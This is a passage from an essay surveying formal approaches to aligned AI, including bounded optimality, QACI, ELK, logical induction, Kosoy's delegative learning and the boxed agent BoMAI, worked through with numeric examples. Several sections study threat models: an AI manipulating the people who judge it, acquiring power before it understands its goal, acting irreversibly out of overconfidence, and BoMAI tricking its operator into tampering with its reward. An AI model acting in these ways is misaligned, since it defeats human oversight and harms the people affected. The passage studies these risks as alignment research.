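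Catt and colleagues claimed to have proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges on AIXI's. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this requires the agent to have a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its real policy is among those it considers. Reflective oracles can provide this, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies them to Self-AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Wyeth's earlier criticism that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It offers a repair in which the agent sometimes acts at random. The repaired agent eventually comes close to the optimum, and how close depends on how much it explores.

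Self-AIXI is also impractical, because it still averages over a vast class of worlds and policies. It matters mainly as a theoretical link to systems that learn a good policy instead of searching from scratch before each action. Catt and colleagues compare it with AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that train a policy on the results of their planning.

### The best program for a given machine

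Imitating an ideal agent's choices may be the wrong aim for a machine with limited time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give the example of a chess program that is certain to find the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose looking for the program that gets the best results on the machine that will run it:

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

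- M is the machine, with its actual speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of programs that M can run.
- E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, E) is the expected score when M runs program l in those environments.

Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded optimal if it runs the best-scoring program its machine can hold. The definition accounts for time spent thinking, because a slow program scores badly if it misses its chance to act. A best program must exist, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2²⁶) candidates, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best one.

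They worked out a simpler case, a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the machine has three ways of reading an address:

| Method | Running time | Chance of choosing the right bin |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| r₂ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| r₃ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it arrives, the machine uses the answer from the best method it has finished. If the machine runs only r₃, it has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time. If it runs r₁ and then r₂, it has r₁'s answer from second 2 and r₂'s from second 7.

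r₃ alone: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
r₁ then r₂: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The most accurate method is therefore not the best program. Running r₂ alone also scores 0.25, and no sequence does better. If the machine always had ten seconds, it should use r₃.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence, using no extra computing power, did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. Their general algorithm finds the best sequence from n methods in a number of steps proportional to n² times the methods' total running time. For the 40 networks, this is about 1.3 million steps, compared with about a trillion possible sequences.

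Finding the best program is rarely this easy, so they also defined a weaker standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′

Here V* is the lowest score in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine with k times the speed or memory of M. A program meets this standard if it can match its best rival when run on a faster or larger machine.

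In the sorting example, a program could run the best method for a deadline of one second, then for two, four and eight seconds, so it would do nothing, then run r₁ twice, then r₃. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer from r₁ after half a second and one from r₃ after 2.75 seconds. At every moment its answer is at least as good as the best sequence's answer on the original machine, even though it has no information about arrival times. The standard is useful only if k is reasonably small. AIXItl's factor of 2¹⁰⁰ is also a constant, but no one can build a machine that much faster.

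The components can also be learned. Suppose each learned method is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its quality is within ε_q of the truth. Russell and Subramanian proved that a program assembled from these methods scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the best possible program. If ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds with high probability, and it assumes that an error on one letter cannot affect the next.

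Bounded optimality has an advantage for formal goals, because the designer uses the score to choose a program and the program need not contain it. But the designer has to be able to compare the scores of different programs. Even the best program may also fall short of Leake's proposal, which requires the agent's actions to be satisfactory. The sorter above, for example, gets only a quarter of its letters right.

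### Training a network to score well

Training a neural network resembles a search for a bounded-optimal program. Developers choose the hardware and the structure of the network, and each possible setting of its internal numbers, called weights, is a program. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in directions that improve the score. This takes far less computation than testing every program, and it is how developers build current AI systems. But the algorithm examines only a tiny fraction of the possible settings and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

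Some training methods also approximate AIXI's planning. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists temporal-difference learning and deep neural networks among the practical substitutes. In temporal-difference learning, the system predicts how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the prediction one step later. Suppose it predicts 5, receives a reward of 1, and then predicts 6 from the new situation. The first prediction should have been closer to 7, so the algorithm might raise it by a tenth of the difference, to 5.2. After many repetitions, the predictions for earlier choices reflect the distant rewards those choices led to, without a search through every future.

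Training can be relied on to approximate the ideal optimiser only if the network can represent the ideal behaviour, its experience covers every relevant situation, and the algorithm finds the highest possible score. No real training run meets these conditions, so developers know how well the network did in the situations they tested, but not how far it falls short of the ideal elsewhere. Average results from past tests are a weaker assurance than the lower bound that AIXItl proves for each action it takes. The network's learned objective may also differ from the goal behind the score.

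### Goals that provide no reward

All these methods need information about the score that a goal such as QACI does not supply.

| Method | What the goal has to provide |
|---|---|
| AIXItl | A reward in every cycle, and provable lower bounds on future reward |
| MC-AIXI-CTW and Self-AIXI | A reward in every cycle |
| Bounded optimality | A way for the designer to compare the expected scores of programs |
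| Training | A score for the network's outputs |

QACI defines a score for every action, but nobody can measure or calculate that score. A developer who wants to train a network to choose the better of two commands according to QACI therefore has no way to tell the training algorithm whether the network chose correctly.

The developer could ask a real person to rate the commands after a week of thought. This would give the network a score to learn from, but the score would come from a different goal. Continuing to train the agent on the person's ratings would also bring back the risk of manipulation that QACI is meant to avoid.

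Using a more general score than reward does not solve the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to scores other than a sum of rewards, but these scores must still be determined by the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The resulting agent is also an ideal that cannot be run as a program.

Designs based on proofs can take any formal goal as input. A Gödel machine takes its score as a set of axioms, and a programmer could write a version of AIXItl that searches for proofs of statements such as "the score of action a is at least 0.3". With QACI as the goal, however, this program would almost certainly prove only that every score is at least 0 in any reasonable time, so it would have to choose an action at random. To do better, it would need a proof about what a person would write after a hypothetical week, in a universe whose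 exact starting state nobody knows.

No published design appears to let an agent act sensibly on an arbitrary formal goal with realistic computing power. Leake's *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* calls its goal "highly uncomputable" and proposes to approximate it with "something like logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The sketch does not specify how an agent would use these probabilities to choose actions, or how much computation it would need before its guesses were worth acting on.

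## Acting on a goal the agent cannot compute

Nobody can calculate the scores that Christiano's 2012 goal and QACI define, so an agent pursuing either goal has to act on a guess. The harm this could do depends on how good the guess is when the agent can first do something irreversible.

### The goal as a pointer

*The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the goal in QACI only has to identify human values, not supply a practical way to calculate them. This is its reply to people who, when they first hear about QACI, often object that no AI could run all the simulations it seems to need, and to others who say that researchers with computers that powerful could upload some humans (copy their minds into a computer) and do without QACI. An AI that keeps improving itself will learn what people value anyway, because people are part of the world it models. If its designers know that some process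 would eventually arrive at the right values, the AI will know that too, and it can find a quicker way to work them out.

One reader compared this to how words refer to things. People can refer to gold without knowing its atomic number, for example as the yellow metal that people have valued throughout history. They can also talk about "the contents of the box" without knowing what it contains. On this view, the formal goal describes the box, and the AI has to infer what is inside.

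The argument requires the AI to make two inferences. It has to learn what people value, and books, conversations and everyday behaviour give it plenty of evidence about that. It also has to conclude that this definition picks out those values, which is a claim about an enormous sum over programs and universes. An AI could therefore understand people very well and still be unsure what its goal requires. The essay accepts that a definition might fail to pick out what people value, in which case the AI would notice and pursue whatever the definition did pick out.

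Dai also thought it unsafe to assume that an AI would handle moral uncertainty correctly by default. The essayist considered handling it an ordinary part of maximising expected value. Dai replied that some moral theories do not fit that framework, and that it is unclear how to handle uncertainty even between those that do. Under QACI, the hypothetical user has to deal with much of this problem, and the AI has to estimate the resulting score.

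### Power before understanding

When Christiano published the 2012 goal, Dai pointed out that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about the goal. Christiano later accepted this as a basic concern, and it was one of his reasons for trying a different definition.

Practice at breaking into computer networks does not necessarily make an AI good at pursuing the 2012 goal. To break into a network, the AI has to predict how software and administrators will respond, and it finds out within seconds or days whether it was right. The 2012 goal requires it to predict what someone would conclude after centuries of reflection in a setting that has never existed, and it never finds out whether it was right.

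Another reader of the pointer essay observed that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly how to design nanotechnology. If so, any AI that understands its goal is already dangerous. The pointer argument is most convincing for an AI far more capable than any person, but it offers little reassurance about the period before AI becomes that capable.

### Questions about real people

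Christiano's later definition appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report is mainly about getting an AI to answer truthfully about things it knows and people do not. For example, an AI guarding a diamond may know that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. Even if researchers solved this problem and could get honest answers to simple questions about an action's consequences, they would still need a way to judge outcomes too complicated for anyone alive today to assess.

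The later definition deals with this by having people pass the judgement on in small steps. A person today considers possible versions of themselves a day from now. They can tell whether each version has eaten enough and is unhurt, and they decide which ones to trust with further decisions. Those future people do the same, and someone far along the chain eventually evaluates the result.

Christiano wanted the definition to depend only on predictions that should be easy for an AI. Some are about the everyday behaviour of people whose AI protects them in the real world. The others are predictions that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. Such an AI has to plan for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for still later copies. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that this is closely analogous to reasoning about a chain of people who trust their successors. The AI needs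 only to predict, for instance, that people who have lost all their power will be unhappy about it, and not what the last person in the chain will say.

Dai replied that the chain may pass through futures that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI that wants power can focus on likely futures, so it might never learn to predict people in a strange, improbable one. Christiano answered that he would want people to delegate only to successors very similar to those who will really exist. He was wary of very alien successors, partly because the AI would have trouble predicting them.

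Dai also asked how anyone would get the last person's opinion about a decision made today, since that person would be busy with their own life. One could copy the person into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it was not living in the real world, a feature of Christiano's earlier goal that he had hoped to avoid. Christiano suggested asking people only what they want for their own future. If the AI then cannot provide that future, it concludes that it should have acted differently at the start.

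Christiano conceded that the strongest form of this idea probably fails. People might become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. But if they reported it, the AI would choose a different course and they would never exist, so they would have a selfish reason to say that all was well. Christiano did not know how to deal with this.

An AI judged by the satisfaction of future people might also find it easier to manipulate them than to help them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes that people who do not live in a future should evaluate it, so making its inhabitants easy to please would not improve the score. Manipulation by someone else is harder to exclude. In one example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. They see nothing wrong with their reasoning. The paper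 proposes considering many versions of the person who saw different advertisements, all of which seemed equally acceptable beforehand. Almost none of the other versions care about paperclips, so the AI should give this person's decision little weight.

But the unusual case is sometimes the healthy one. If people slowly lost their judgement in most possible atmospheres but not in air like ours, averaging over atmospheres would make conclusions reached with impaired judgement look normal. The AI therefore also needs a preference for conditions like those people are adapted to. The report describes the whole scheme as tentative.

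The later definition makes the AI's task easier, but its result depends on how the AI interprets questions about people. The result could therefore change if the AI's concepts change. Leake insisted on a mathematical goal partly to prevent this.

### Prices for unproved statements

An agent that keeps a fully mathematical goal needs a way to assign probabilities to facts it has not had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. A reasoner can find out whether the digit is a 7 by thinking for long enough, without observing anything new. Standard probability theory does not allow it to be uncertain in the meantime. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be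 as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. Each day, a slow process of deduction may prove more theorems. Traders use the current and past prices to decide what to buy and sell.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible profits do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

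The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the trader takes on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that such a trader could detect, the trader would make unlimited money from it, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

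Garrabrant and colleagues also gave a program that produces such prices. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which this large trader neither buys nor sells. To ensure such prices exist, they require trades to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise a statement such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

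Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes rapidly longer to finish as its input grows, and no general proof covers every input. Let φₙ be the statement that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be its price on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

The price for a late input approaches $1 by day n, even if the program would not finish running on that input until long afterwards. Similarly, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

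These results support part of the pointer argument, since they show that a program can learn to make well-founded guesses about computations it cannot finish. But the agent still needs cases to learn from. For QACI, it might prove facts about tiny universes and short files, then look for patterns that also hold in the full definition. Nobody knows whether such patterns would reveal much about what a human user would write.

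The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular early date. For every margin of error ε, there is some day N after which the price stays within ε of the right value, but there is no limit on how late N can be. Someone could replace all the prices on the first million days with random numbers, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can earn only a limited amount in a million days. If the agent had to make its most important decision on day 1,000, the criterion would allow any answer.

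If the chosen axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1, so even unlimited time does not decide the statement. A goal that needs an oracle might raise such questions. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program is impractical, uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions, including decisions about which questions deserve more thought. An agent uncertain about its goal would need to make those decisions.

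### The best estimate an efficient program can give

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from a bet about a car's number plate. A friend says that 7614829 is not prime and offers odds of 10 to 1. You can't factor the number in your head, but you know that about one in ln(n) numbers near n is prime, and you can see that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The probability that it is prime is therefore about

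1/ln(7614829) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy rounds the first term to 0.06 and gets about 22 per cent. If you win $10 when the number is prime and lose $1 otherwise, the bet has an expected value of 0.24 × 10 − 0.76 × 1, or about $1.64. Accepting is reasonable, but you would lose because the number is 271 × 28099, which is not prime.

Kosoy's definition compares an estimator with all its efficient rivals over a whole class of questions. An estimator P is optimal if, for every rival Q that runs in polynomial time,

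E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

- x is a question drawn at random from those of size k.
- f(x) is the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- E is the average over the questions.
- ε(k) is an allowance for error that, in the basic version, shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any similar fraction as k grows.

An estimator scored on squared error does best, on average, by giving its honest probability. If 24 per cent of a class of numbers are prime and no efficient program can tell which, answering 0.24 every time gives an average squared error of 0.24 × 0.76² + 0.76 × 0.24² ≈ 0.18, compared with 0.24 for answering 0 every time. Kosoy also proved that, under certain conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated, so that when they give a probability of about 0.7, the answer is yes about 70 per cent of the time.

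For a variant of the definition with a different allowance for error, Kosoy proved that every such problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator can receive "advice", a short string of extra information supplied from outside. The proof is simple because the advice can be the best program, though someone still has to find that program. The estimator needs no advice if another program can efficiently generate questions together with answers that are right on average. For example, factoring large numbers is hard, but anyone can multiply two known primes to make a factoring question whose answer they already know. The estimator can then try every program up to a certain length on the generated examples and keep the one with the smallest error.

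No one can generate correct examples for QACI in this way. Good average accuracy over many questions is also a weak safeguard for one decision, because the estimator could still be badly wrong on the question that determines whether the agent does something irreversible. The definition means very little for a single fixed yes-or-no question, since one of the programs "print yes" and "print no" always answers it correctly.

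In an online discussion, Kosoy used this theory to argue against Christiano's indirect normativity. The advice needed to estimate the result of a long reflection might take as much computation to produce as the reflection itself, so Kosoy suspected that no one could build an agent to pursue such a goal. Christiano replied that people can pursue abstract goals effectively. Kosoy answered that they can do this only for very special goals, because they have learned their intuitions about mathematics from statements with short proofs. Christiano agreed that optimal estimates were almost certainly out of reach. But he thought an agent could still do its best to maximise the output of an elaborate process of reflection, and that this would be good enough if the agent was close to optimal on shorter-term problems such as gathering resources.

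Kosoy's argument gives more reason to doubt that good estimates can be guaranteed than to doubt that useful ones are possible. A person can often guess what a friend would decide after a year of thought, without a theorem about how accurate such guesses are. But Christiano's reply also shows why the order of events matters, because the agent he describes would be very good at gathering resources while it still had only a rough idea of what they were for.

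Kosoy suggested generating artificial agents with known goals, training an AI to infer those goals from behaviour, and then applying the AI to humans. Christiano objected that this would work only if the AI could not tell the artificial agents from real people. An AI might tell them apart by observing that people solve Sudoku puzzles, for example, even if it could not reproduce how they do it. Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate agents that were even vaguely human.

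### Acting too soon

Suppose an agent is considering an irreversible act, such as replacing a country's legal system. Its goal has one correct meaning, but the agent has not worked out whether it is A or B. The act is worth 1 if the goal means A and −5 if it means B. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent can also wait, which costs 0.1 and reveals the correct meaning, and then act only if it is A. If p is the agent's probability for A, then

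value of acting now = p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5
value of waiting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − 0.1 = p − 0.1

Acting now is better only if 6p − 5 > p − 0.1, which means that p must exceed 0.98.

| Probability of A | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

An agent that had reasoned well might give A a probability of 0.9 and wait. An overconfident agent with the same evidence might give it 0.99 and act. At 0.9, acting is worth only half as much as waiting and has a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 5. The overconfident agent has the right goal and would have understood it correctly after a short delay, but it is surer of A than the evidence justifies.

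If L is the loss under B and c is the cost of waiting, the threshold is 1 − c/L, as long as waiting is better than never acting. With a loss of 5,000 instead of 5, the agent would have to be 99.998 per cent sure. If the loss is 5 and the cost of waiting is 0.5, perhaps because a rival is about to act, 90 per cent would be enough. Pressure to move quickly therefore makes even a rational agent act when it is less sure of its interpretation of the goal.

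Waiting is still useful if it gives only partial information. Suppose further thought identifies the correct meaning nine times out of ten, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for A. If it acts only when its thinking favours A, the value of waiting is

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.66

This is less than 0.8 but more than the 0.4 it expects from acting immediately. The threshold for acting immediately falls from 0.98 to about 0.96.

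An agent has a reason to wait only if it expects to know more later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that logical inductors have strong trust in their own reasoning process. But this trust develops over time, and the logical induction criterion does not guarantee that an agent will have it when it faces its first dangerous choice.

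### Limiting early mistakes

A developer could test how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy by giving it formal goals that are hard for it to work out but whose answers people can check later. If the agent is right only 90 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence, the developer could lower its confidence estimates or require more certainty before it acts. This would detect general overconfidence but might miss errors specific to the real goal, since nobody can check the agent's answers about it.

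The agent could also focus on keeping people's options open. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, one of the people working on ARC's plans says they would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to figure out what they want. Such an AI would not have to finish working out human values, because people would keep doing that themselves. But an AI might take control of an industry to protect people's future choices and, in doing so, remove some of the choices they have now.

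Kosoy's Hippocratic principle is a more direct safeguard. It requires an AI not to make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Suppose that, in the example above, the user would do nothing without the AI and gives A a probability of 0.8. By the user's beliefs, acting is worth 6 × 0.8 − 5 = −0.2, so the principle forbids it even if the AI is 99 per cent sure of A. If the user's probability were 0.9, acting would be worth 0.4 and the principle would allow it, although waiting would be twice as good. The principle therefore protects against an AI that is more confident than its user, but not when the user is overconfident too.

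To fit QACI, the principle would have to work without referring directly to a person's values and beliefs, since the pointer essay describes avoiding them as QACI's main advantage over PreDCA. The adapted version would need to compare the AI's actions with something else. An obvious choice is the score for doing nothing, but the agent cannot compute that score either. If it overestimates how much better an action is than doing nothing, the safeguard fails for the same reason as the original decision.

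A reader commenting on Leake's plan recalled the idea that a robust alignment method should degrade gracefully, so that avoiding catastrophe does not depend on superhuman ability. A researcher at Orthogonal replied that QACI now scores actions instead of worlds, which should allow a weaker system to choose a more modest action. Such a system might write a textbook or give people readable advice on getting through the most dangerous period of AI development. A stronger system might explain how to build an AI that accepts correction.

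Advice is safer than direct action because someone can read it and reject it. Suppose readers accept every good proposal and catch 19 out of 20 bad ones before anyone carries them out. In the example, the expected loss under B then falls from 5 to 0.25. The agent now needs to assign A a probability of only 0.6 for advising to be better than waiting.

However, a weak agent that scores actions will not necessarily choose to give advice. If it can run a dangerous program, it may do so because it has misjudged that action's score. The designers would have to restrict the agent to producing text and make sure that people read the text before acting on it. The agent would also need to understand QACI well enough to tell useful advice from useless, and its readers would have to understand the advice well enough to notice when it was wrong.

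## How good an approximation has to be

Leake requires the real AI's actions to be satisfactory, but does not define the word. A builder could ask the agent to take the same action as the ideal optimiser, to get almost the same expected value, or to keep its results above a fixed floor. These standards can disagree. Suppose that the ideal optimiser would take action A:

| Action | Result | Matches the ideal action | Expected value within 0.05 of the ideal | Never scores below 0.6 |
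|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always scores 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 99 per cent chance of 1, otherwise 0 | No | Yes (0.99) | No |
| C | Always scores 0.7 | No | No (0.7) | Yes |

Matching the action is stricter than it needs to be, because two commands that differ by a comma may do equally well. Matching the expected value permits B, which has a one in a hundred chance of the worst result. The floor excludes B but accepts C, which gives up almost a third of the available value. In ordinary speech, "satisfactory" is closest to the floor. A real agent can't exclude every accident, so the floor also needs a tolerated probability of failure:

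P(score < F) ≤ δ

Here F is the lowest acceptable score and δ is the largest acceptable chance of falling below it.

It is hard to set F for QACI, whose scores rank actions but don't show whether any of them would be a catastrophe.

### Rare disasters

An agent can be close to the ideal on average and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose it matches the ideal optimiser in 99.5 per cent of its decisions and fails irreversibly in the rest. If each decision is worth 1 when it goes well and 0 when it fails, the agent loses only 0.5 per cent of the value per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one failure is

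1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions worth one point each and has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing at each one. If the first failure also destroys the value of every later decision, the agent can expect to collect about 198 points, so it loses about 80 per cent of the possible value over its life. To keep the total chance of failure below 1 per cent, the agent could fail in no more than about one decision in 100,000.

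The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the agent's failures all came from one misunderstanding, and there was a 0.5 per cent chance that it had this misunderstanding, the chance of disaster would stay at 0.5 per cent however many decisions it made. Testers who see only the average failure rate can't distinguish the two cases.

### Regret and its assumptions

Theorists who study learning agents usually measure the shortfall as regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the expected value of the best policy for an environment minus the expected value of the agent's policy. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the agent's average performance approaches the best possible. If regret is √T, for example, the agent has lost 10 points after 100 rounds (0.1 a round) and 100 points after 10,000 rounds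 (0.01 a round).

Such theorems often assume that no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy gives a simple example of what happens otherwise. In World 1, the agent earns 1 point a round as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In World 2, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. If it starts with *a* with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is

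World 1: (1 − p) × T
World 2: p × T

Regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the two worlds, so no algorithm can have slowly growing regret in both. Kosoy calls a state that causes such a permanent loss a "trap".

Theorists commonly avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. In some episodic theories the world resets after each episode, while in others a trapped agent is compared only with what was still achievable from inside the trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind over a wide enough class of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the treatment of traps a big open question, since the real world is full of them, death being the most obvious.

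Unlimited computing power would not help in Kosoy's example, because an ideal optimiser that considered both worlds equally likely would also lose half the value on average. Regret compares the agent with one that already knows its world, which is a harder standard than matching an ideal optimiser that has to learn. High regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent approximates the ideal optimiser poorly, since the ideal optimiser might be in danger too.

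Regret bounds also usually assume that the true world is among those the agent considers. AIXI can come close to meeting this condition by considering every program. A bounded agent can't, because the physical world is far too complex for it to compute (Appel and Kosoy, 2025, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*). Any set of models that included an exact description of the world would be intractably large.

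### Asking before acting

Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to prove guarantees under weaker assumptions. In the 2019 paper, the agent deals with traps by handing some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the advisor chooses, and the agent learns from the choice.

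Suppose the agent wants to pull a lever that is harmless under one hypothesis and floods the building under another. The advisor sometimes pulls the lever if it is harmless and never pulls it if it causes a flood, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor pulls the lever, the agent can rule out the flood hypothesis. If the advisor keeps leaving the lever alone, the harmless hypothesis becomes less probable until the agent discards it.

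Let h be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds it cares about. For a fixed set of hypotheses, Kosoy proved that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million gives a regret of a million and 100 delegations. Regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

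The constant factors matter a lot. The bound on the loss per round is proportional to N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor is about 31,600. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound would not guarantee anything until the horizon exceeded 10¹⁸ rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not prove this. The theorem also assumes that the true world is one of a finite list, that it has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent knows its rewards.

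An agent pursuing QACI would have trouble finding a suitable advisor. A person can recognise many actions that would kill people or destroy equipment, but would find it harder to tell whether an unusual action would permanently lower the score of a goal nobody can compute. The guarantee no longer holds if the advisor gets even one such judgement wrong.

### Models that leave things open

Another part of Kosoy's programme, infra-Bayesianism, weakens the requirement that the agent considers the true world. A model can leave some things unspecified by assigning each action a set of probability distributions instead of one. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent then maximises the lowest expected value across the set, as if an adversary chose the distribution.

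Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how a plate will move, but not what the people around it will do. Suppose a short route to the table succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.95, depending on what people do, and a long route succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. If a success is worth 1 point, the routes' lowest expected values are 0.6 and 0.7, so the robot takes the long route. The model is true as long as the real probabilities stay within these ranges, even if they change from day to day or depend on what the robot did before.

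Regret now has a different benchmark. For a model M and an algorithm π, Appel and Kosoy define it as

Regret(π, M, T) = max(θ fits M) [T × v(M) − R(π, θ, T)]

- v(M) is the highest worst-case value that any action has under M, which is 0.7 for the robot.
- θ is an environment whose behaviour stays within the ranges that M allows.
- R(π, θ, T) is the total reward that π expects to collect in θ over T rounds.

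If the long route succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the robot earns about 75 points in 100 rounds, more than the benchmark of 70. But if people would always have made way for it, the short route would have earned 95. So the robot can have no regret on this measure and still earn about 20 points less than it could have. If its list of models also includes a more precise one that turns out to be true, the robot has to do better, because the guarantee applies to every true model on the list.

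Appel and Kosoy found upper and lower limits on regret for such agents. The limits don't quite meet, but they are close enough to determine which sets of models an agent can learn with regret that grows like a power of T smaller than 1. When the agent learns over T separate episodes in a world with a finite number of states, regret grows at most like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm that achieves the √T bound isn't computationally efficient, and it isn't known whether an efficient one can match it.

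Researchers have begun to run agents of this kind. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares them with classical agents when the true world is missing from the models considered, and reports that they are more robust in the worst case. Traps remain a problem. Infra-Bayesianism isn't designed to address them, and asking an advisor, which is, still requires the true world to be among the models considered.

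### Matching a person

A builder could also give up on the ideal and ask only that the agent do as well as a human. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints and types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward.

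At the start of an episode, BoMAI either plans with the most probable model of its world or lets a human mentor choose all the actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. This replaces random exploration, which fails in general environments according to the follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

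Cohen and colleagues proved that

lim inf [V(BoMAI) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0

where V is the expected reward in an episode and the limit is over the number of episodes. For any margin, however small, BoMAI does worse than the mentor by more than that margin in only a finite number of episodes. The mentor's share of the work also shrinks to nothing. BoMAI calls on the mentor with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, so the information it expects to collect in each episode is at least proportional to the square of that probability. It starts with a finite amount to learn, so the squares must have a finite sum. The probability therefore falls, roughly speaking, faster than 1/√i, where i is the number of the episode. A probability of exactly 1/√i would mean about 200 mentor episodes in the first 10,000.

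The sealed room is meant to make power over the outside world useless to BoMAI. It can affect the outside only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about. But BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that the operator could be tricked into starting a process that changes this number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one does.

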